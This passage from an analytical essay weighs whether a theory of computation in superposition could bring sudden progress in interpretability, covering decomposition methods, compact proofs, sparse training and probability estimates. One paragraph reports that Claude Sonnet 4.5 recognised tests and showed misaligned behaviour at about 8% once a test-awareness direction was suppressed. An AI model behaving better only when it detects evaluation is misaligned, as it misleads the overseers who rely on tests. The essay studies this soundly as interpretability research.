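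A nonlinear response isn't enough to identify a feature. If three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart and each response is the square of the reading, then f is 1.5 times the squared length of x, however the three directions are rotated. The theorem excludes this case because the slope of a square grows without limit. But a response could match a square over the range that a network normally uses and flatten out beyond it. The algorithm would then need inputs that never occur in practice to identify the directions.

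The theorem also covers less of computation in superposition than its title suggests, because its guarantee allows for more features than input dimensions but not for more functions than neurons. Any one output of an MLP block has the form of f, with one term for each neuron. In the 67-million-parameter model, each block reads 768 dimensions with 3,072 neurons, so it would count as superposition under the theorem. But the directions recovered would be the neurons' input weights, which the analyst already has. If those neurons computed 10,000 functions, the layer would only approximate a sum of 10,000 responses. If that approximation were close enough for the theorem to apply, the functions' directions would have to match those of the neurons.

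### Checking 500 billion ANDs with five readings

An analyst who already knows the feature directions can check a layer much more easily. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, a version of *The Ball and the Box*, show that in their layer of threshold units with a shared bias, whether every AND is correct depends only on the most extreme readings. On any one input, all the ANDs are correct if three conditions hold:

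- The two smallest readings of active features add up to more than the bias.
- The largest reading of an active feature and the largest of an inactive feature add up to less than the bias.
- The two largest readings of inactive features add up to less than the bias.

Suppose the bias is 1.5, the two smallest active readings are 0.85 and 0.9, the largest active reading is 1.2, and the two largest inactive readings are 0.25 and 0.22. Two active readings then total at least 1.75, which is above the bias. One active and one inactive reading total at most 1.45, and two inactive readings at most 0.47, so every AND is correct. If the largest inactive reading were 0.35, an active and an inactive reading could total 1.55, and the layer would compute a false AND.

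For a million features, these five readings determine the results of about 500 billion ANDs. With 10,000 dimensions, calculating the readings takes about 10 billion multiplications, while checking every pair would take another 500 billion additions. The reduction in computation is much larger for ANDs of three features, because eight readings are enough to check all of the roughly 170 quadrillion.

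The check covers one input at a time, so an analyst would have to sample inputs to estimate how often the layer fails. If 3 million random inputs produced no errors, the failure rate would be below one in a million with about 95% confidence. A layer that used only some of the pairs could fail the check because of a pair it never uses, but a pass would still be conclusive. The check is hard to apply to a language model, mainly because nobody knows the feature directions, but also because the model's outputs don't all use the same weights and bias.

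### Proofs as a test of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposed using proofs to measure how well someone understands a network. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without any understanding of how it works. A much shorter proof has to rely on some regularity in the weights. If an explanation of the network leads to a short proof that its accuracy is close to the measured value, the explanation must capture much of what the network does.

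"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests its approach on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. An argument that only had to compare pairs of values would involve 4,096 cases, but would also have to show that the rest of the input couldn't change the result.

Unstructured noise makes such proofs difficult. The explanation accounts for part of each weight matrix, and the proof has to bound the effect of the rest. If there are 10,000 leftover errors of up to 0.001 each, their total could be as large as 10, though with random signs it would usually be about 0.1. Proving the smaller figure requires examining how the individual errors combine, which makes the proof long again. The problem grows with each layer. Interference in a network that computes in superposition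 may well be this kind of noise. If so, a theory could still estimate how often the network fails, but it might not lead to short proofs that cover every input.

### Training without so much superposition

Another option is to train networks that are easier to read. In 2025, OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were small, and many of their neurons matched natural concepts.

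Making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to read but the models less capable. Larger models had a better tradeoff, but OpenAI found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The theory suggests one reason for the lost capability, which is that, as with universal AND, giving each function its own neuron can take far more neurons than having functions share them. If capable models depend on this kind of sharing, removing it will always make them less capable for their size. If they don't, sparse training could make much of the theory unnecessary for new models.

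### How close the methods come to the five requirements

A finished theory should identify a layer's functions, separate real connections from interference, show which features the model uses, explain the remainder and predict rare failures. Parameter decomposition is the only method here that has decomposed a whole language model trained in the ordinary way, and it uses only a few ideas from the theory. The check on extreme readings uses the theory most directly, but the analyst must already know the features.

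| Method | Requirements it meets | Largest scale | Use of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition | Functions and the features in use, in toy networks | About 50 neurons over two or three layers | As motivation and for comparison |
| Adversarial decomposition | Partly shows which weights the model uses, and measures the remainder without explaining it | Language model with 67 million parameters | For one penalty and for limits on the adversary |
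| Liu's algorithm | Functions, if each has its own response | A theorem for any size | None, since it has its own theory of sums of responses |
| Check on extreme readings | Failures on a given input, and failure rates through sampling | Any layer of the assumed form with known features | Direct |
| Compact proofs | A guaranteed limit on failures | Small transformers on toy tasks | None |
| Weight-sparse training | Functions and real connections, for simple tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | None, since it tries to avoid superposition |

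## Whether a finished theory would bring sudden progress

Even if trained models do compute in superposition, the theory describes them correctly, and someone can recover the encoding from a large model, interpretability could still improve slowly. We need some reason to expect the benefits all at once, and the usual one is that theory has already produced one sudden advance.

### From the toy model to 34 million units

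Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, use this history to argue for investing in theory. Elhage and colleagues published their toy model in September 2022. In autumn 2023, two groups used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable directions in small language models. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported doing the same in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released eleven weeks earlier. Greenspan and colleagues put the time from the toy model to widespread use at under a year. That is slightly too short, since the first papers they cite came out about a year after the toy model, but moving from a toy network to a commercial one in 20 months is still fast.

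The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than the theory, though. Shi and colleagues trace it to work on sparse coding from 1996 and 2003. The toy model gave researchers a reason to try this old tool on a new problem, because if a network stores sparse features along overlapping directions, a method that looks for sparse sums of directions should find them. The training objective of a sparse autoencoder doesn't use the toy model's polygons or sudden switches. Someone might have tried the method anyway, since it can work without superposition. The theory probably led researchers to the method sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

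Progress after the theory of storage was fast partly because a suitable tool already existed. Computation in superposition has no obvious ready-made tool, so researchers had to invent parameter decomposition. More than two years after Hänni and colleagues' 2024 paper, that method still takes little from the theory. However, the theory is also much less complete than the theory of storage was in 2022.

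Greenspan and colleagues call the result a "measurable phase change" in how researchers interpret networks, but they don't measure that change. The number of features jumped, but in Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, the share of units that never fired in their test sample also rose with dictionary size. The last column follows from the first two.

| Units in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Units that fired |
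|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many units as the smallest but only about 11 times as many that fired. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. He counts more than 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, or 3% of a billion. Counting only the units that fired gives about 1%.

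Understanding improved much less. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked rigorous ways to test whether their features captured the model's computations. Shi and colleagues later assessed 50 questions that researchers had posed in 2022 and 2025. They judged that two had been answered yes, six no and 31 in part, while eight remained open and three needed restating. One of the two positive answers was that dictionary learning can run on a frontier model, but one of the six negative answers was that it does not return the model's own directions.

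The dictionaries did make researchers better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Earlier unsupervised methods, such as principal component analysis, found some important directions but few that stood for a single concept. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), sparse autoencoders have since helped researchers extract a model's hidden goal and discover that models plan ahead. The dictionaries are therefore a partial precedent for sudden progress, since they quickly improved discovery without a similar improvement in reading algorithms.

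### How small improvements could add up to a jump

A better argument for sudden progress than the precedent is that errors compound over long computations, so a modest improvement at each step can make a large difference. In attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, 80% of the influence per step came from interpretable units. The table starts from that share and shows how much influence would avoid every error node if it rose.

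| Share explained at each step | Over 2 steps | Over 10 steps | Over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 96% | 82% | 67% |

Going from 80% to 98% per step would improve two-step explanations by half and make 20-step explanations possible for the first time. A theory could bring that whole improvement at once if most of the error at each step had a single cause, such as transcoders representing interference as if it were computation. But the known failures of dictionaries have several causes, and some of them, such as absorption, don't require superposition. Fixing them one at a time would bring gradual improvement, one row of the table at a time.

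In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao uses debugging as an analogy. A programmer who inserts print statements into faulty code learns a little from each experiment, but with a proper debugger the programmer suddenly notices many wrong assumptions. The analogy works best if the debugger shows everything. A debugger that hid a third of the variables, without indicating which, would leave many of those assumptions in place.

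Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero under the strictest tests of interpretability researchers can devise. Progress on such tests is likely to look abrupt even if it isn't, because a method could improve steadily for years and still score zero until its errors fell below some threshold. To be convincing, a sudden improvement should therefore also show up on a measure that gives partial credit.

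### The dispute over theory and usefulness

Researchers have hoped from the start that theory would make the rest of interpretability possible. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described resolving superposition as the foundation for the field's later goals. Greenspan and colleagues still believe in moving from theory to tools, but they propose starting again with renormalisation, a framework from physics for describing a system at coarser scales while controlling the effect of the discarded detail. They chose a different theory partly because sparse autoencoders inherited the toy model's assumption that features are directions. Their paper is evidence that some theorists expect basic theory to pay off, but not that they expect computation in superposition to provide that payoff.

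Gao argues more broadly for trying to understand networks fully. A method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working on the next model, while an explanation of why it works is more likely to carry over or at least give researchers some warning. But his plan is gradual. Researchers would first build an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, a language model from 2018, then use what they learned to build an interpretable GPT-2. He lists parameter decomposition and several other theories among the promising directions, and concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible".

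Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has moved the other way. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody knew how useful a given reduction in error was. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few dictionary units would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

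The team's main example of useful work needed very little theory. When Anthropic tested its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When its researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionary units did no better.

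Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he argued for the more modest goal of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other safety methods to fill the gaps. That may be enough for many purposes, but it would not rule out a rare failure or a hidden goal. A theory that covered every input would help most in those cases.

Google DeepMind calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants to judge it by results on tasks. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance, least of all within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both commenters can be right. The objection is a good reason to fund theory before it has any uses. But a step change is a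 gain in what interpretability can do, so tasks are the right way to tell whether one has happened.

Other obstacles to complete reverse-engineering could limit the gain from a finished theory of computation in superposition. Google DeepMind's list of obstacles starts with superposition but also includes self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one part, making the experiment's result misleading. The list also includes the complexity that arises when models use tools and hold long conversations. A finished theory might help with self-repair by showing which components back each other up, but it would do little about the complexity of tools and long conversations.

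It is also uncertain whether the theory is right. Hänni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their whole approach might be confused and that it was unclear whether even a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues still listed whether superposition holds in trained models as an open question. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that even if the theory were right, models would still contain more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. To be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, an analyst would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. A correct theory might let a computer do this check without making the model understandable to a person.

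### Published dates

Amodei says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also bet strongly that, on its 2025 trajectory, interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models by 2030 to 2035. He compares this to a medical scan, which can reveal a tumour without explaining how the body works. The field could therefore meet both targets without reading any algorithm from the weights.

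Neither forecast is about the theory of computation in superposition. Amodei also bases his on continued progress rather than a sudden jump. He worries that AI systems will advance too quickly for interpretability to keep up, and he thought they could match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027.

### Help from AI systems

AI systems may speed up work on the theory itself. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. Many came with formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step, but OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without them could contain errors.

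Several gaps in the theory are ordinary mathematical problems that such a system could attempt. Hänni and colleagues' proof for deep circuits is incomplete, and the exact threshold for two layers is unknown. Shi and colleagues also ask how wide a layer must be if each linear readout is followed by a simple nonlinear function. The known bounds for other kinds of decoder grow roughly in proportion to s or to s², and nobody has proved which is closer for this one. Formal checking would be especially valuable here, since it might have exposed the error in the first version of the circuits-in-superposition construction before anyone built on it.

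A proof checker can't test whether a definition fits a real network. If features in language models are mostly dense or curved, even a large number of verified theorems about sparse Boolean features would not help much. The claim that training produces computation in superposition is also not yet a precise conjecture. Shi and colleagues note that a guarantee that it does would have to specify the architecture, the loss and the starting weights, and show that the network itself computes the features.

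AI systems can also help with experiments. Anthropic already uses them to label dictionary units, and Google DeepMind reports that agents can run some of its investigations. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that an interpretability agenda is promising if it could succeed given ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. By that standard, work that looks very limited today could still be worthwhile.

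Cheap AI labour would make it harder to tell whether the theory had caused a sudden improvement. If agents ran a hundred times as many experiments, interpretability might improve suddenly with its existing methods, though the same labour would also speed up the development of new models. To credit the theory, researchers would have to show that methods based on it improved much more than other methods given the same labour.

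### What could delay its use

Recovery may take a lot of compute even with a correct theory. Shi and colleagues report that training dictionaries for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. Parameter decomposition currently needs a helper network many times larger than the weights being split. Greenspan and colleagues think compute could be an obstacle for their own tools too, and warn that guarantees proved for idealised networks may weaken in real ones.

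Validating a finished theory's results could take longer than computing them, because no language model comes with a list of its true features to check against. For years, researchers might be unable to tell a correct theory from other promising methods. Shi and colleagues found no independent audit of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs comparable to the audits of sparse autoencoders. Even for sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind says that six months after the 2023 results, it had learned little about whether they could interpret any activation.

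Models also change while researchers study them. The theory describes what happens as one input passes through the layers. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts runs through its layers about 10,000 times, and part of its algorithm lies in the text it writes and rereads. Google DeepMind says most existing interpretability techniques struggle with this kind of behaviour. Still, a general theory should stay useful longer than a diagram of one model, as long as new models contain layers of neurons. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet came out eleven weeks after the model, which suggests that a method can keep up with new models once researchers have a working recipe.

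### Multiplying the four conditions

A step change requires all four conditions. The table gives three sets of probabilities for meeting them by the end of 2030, which are illustrative and not survey results. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it have been met, so multiplying the four gives the probability of a step change even if the conditions aren't independent.

| Condition | Sceptical | Middle | Optimistic |
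|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models compute this way | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The theory correctly describes what the weights encode | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Someone can recover the encoding from a large model at feasible cost | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The gain arrives abruptly | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **All four** | **0.2%** | **2.4%** | **17%** |

The middle values reflect the evidence only loosely. Small networks compute in superposition when trained with some loss functions, but the evidence from language models is indirect. The theory still mostly covers Boolean features and has trouble with deep networks. The largest decomposed model has 67 million parameters. Progress in the precedent was only partly sudden. Someone could reasonably change any of these values by a factor of two.

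The product is small even in the optimistic column, where every condition is rated more likely than not. The four values would have to average about 0.84 for the overall chance to reach 50%. The first three conditions together give the chance of a working theory by 2030, whether or not its benefits come suddenly. That chance is 6% in the middle column and 29% in the optimistic one.

If the experiment on compound words proved beyond doubt that language models compute in superposition, that would settle only one condition, and the middle estimate would rise from 2.4% to 4.8%. A clear negative result could lower it to nearly zero. The table lists observations that should change each value.

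| Condition | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models compute this way | One layer computes more compounds than it has neurons, and later layers use them | The count levels off well below the number of neurons, in large models as well as small ones |
| The theory is correct | It predicts from the weights which readable features a network uses, and interventions confirm this | Most important features turn out to be dense or curved, or each new architecture needs its own theory |
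| Recovery is feasible | Independent runs find the same components in a model with billions of parameters, for less compute than its training took | Decomposition costs grow faster than model size, or adversarial tests keep breaking the results |
| The gain is abrupt | Within a year or so, explanations of ten-step computations go from rare to routine | Developers adopt parts of the theory one at a time, and simple methods keep matching the results |

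The last row needs a baseline that researchers fix in advance. They could choose a set of long computations now, record each year how much of them the best methods explain, and publish the trend. Without such a record, supporters and sceptics could each interpret a good year as they liked, either as a step change or as a continuation of the trend.
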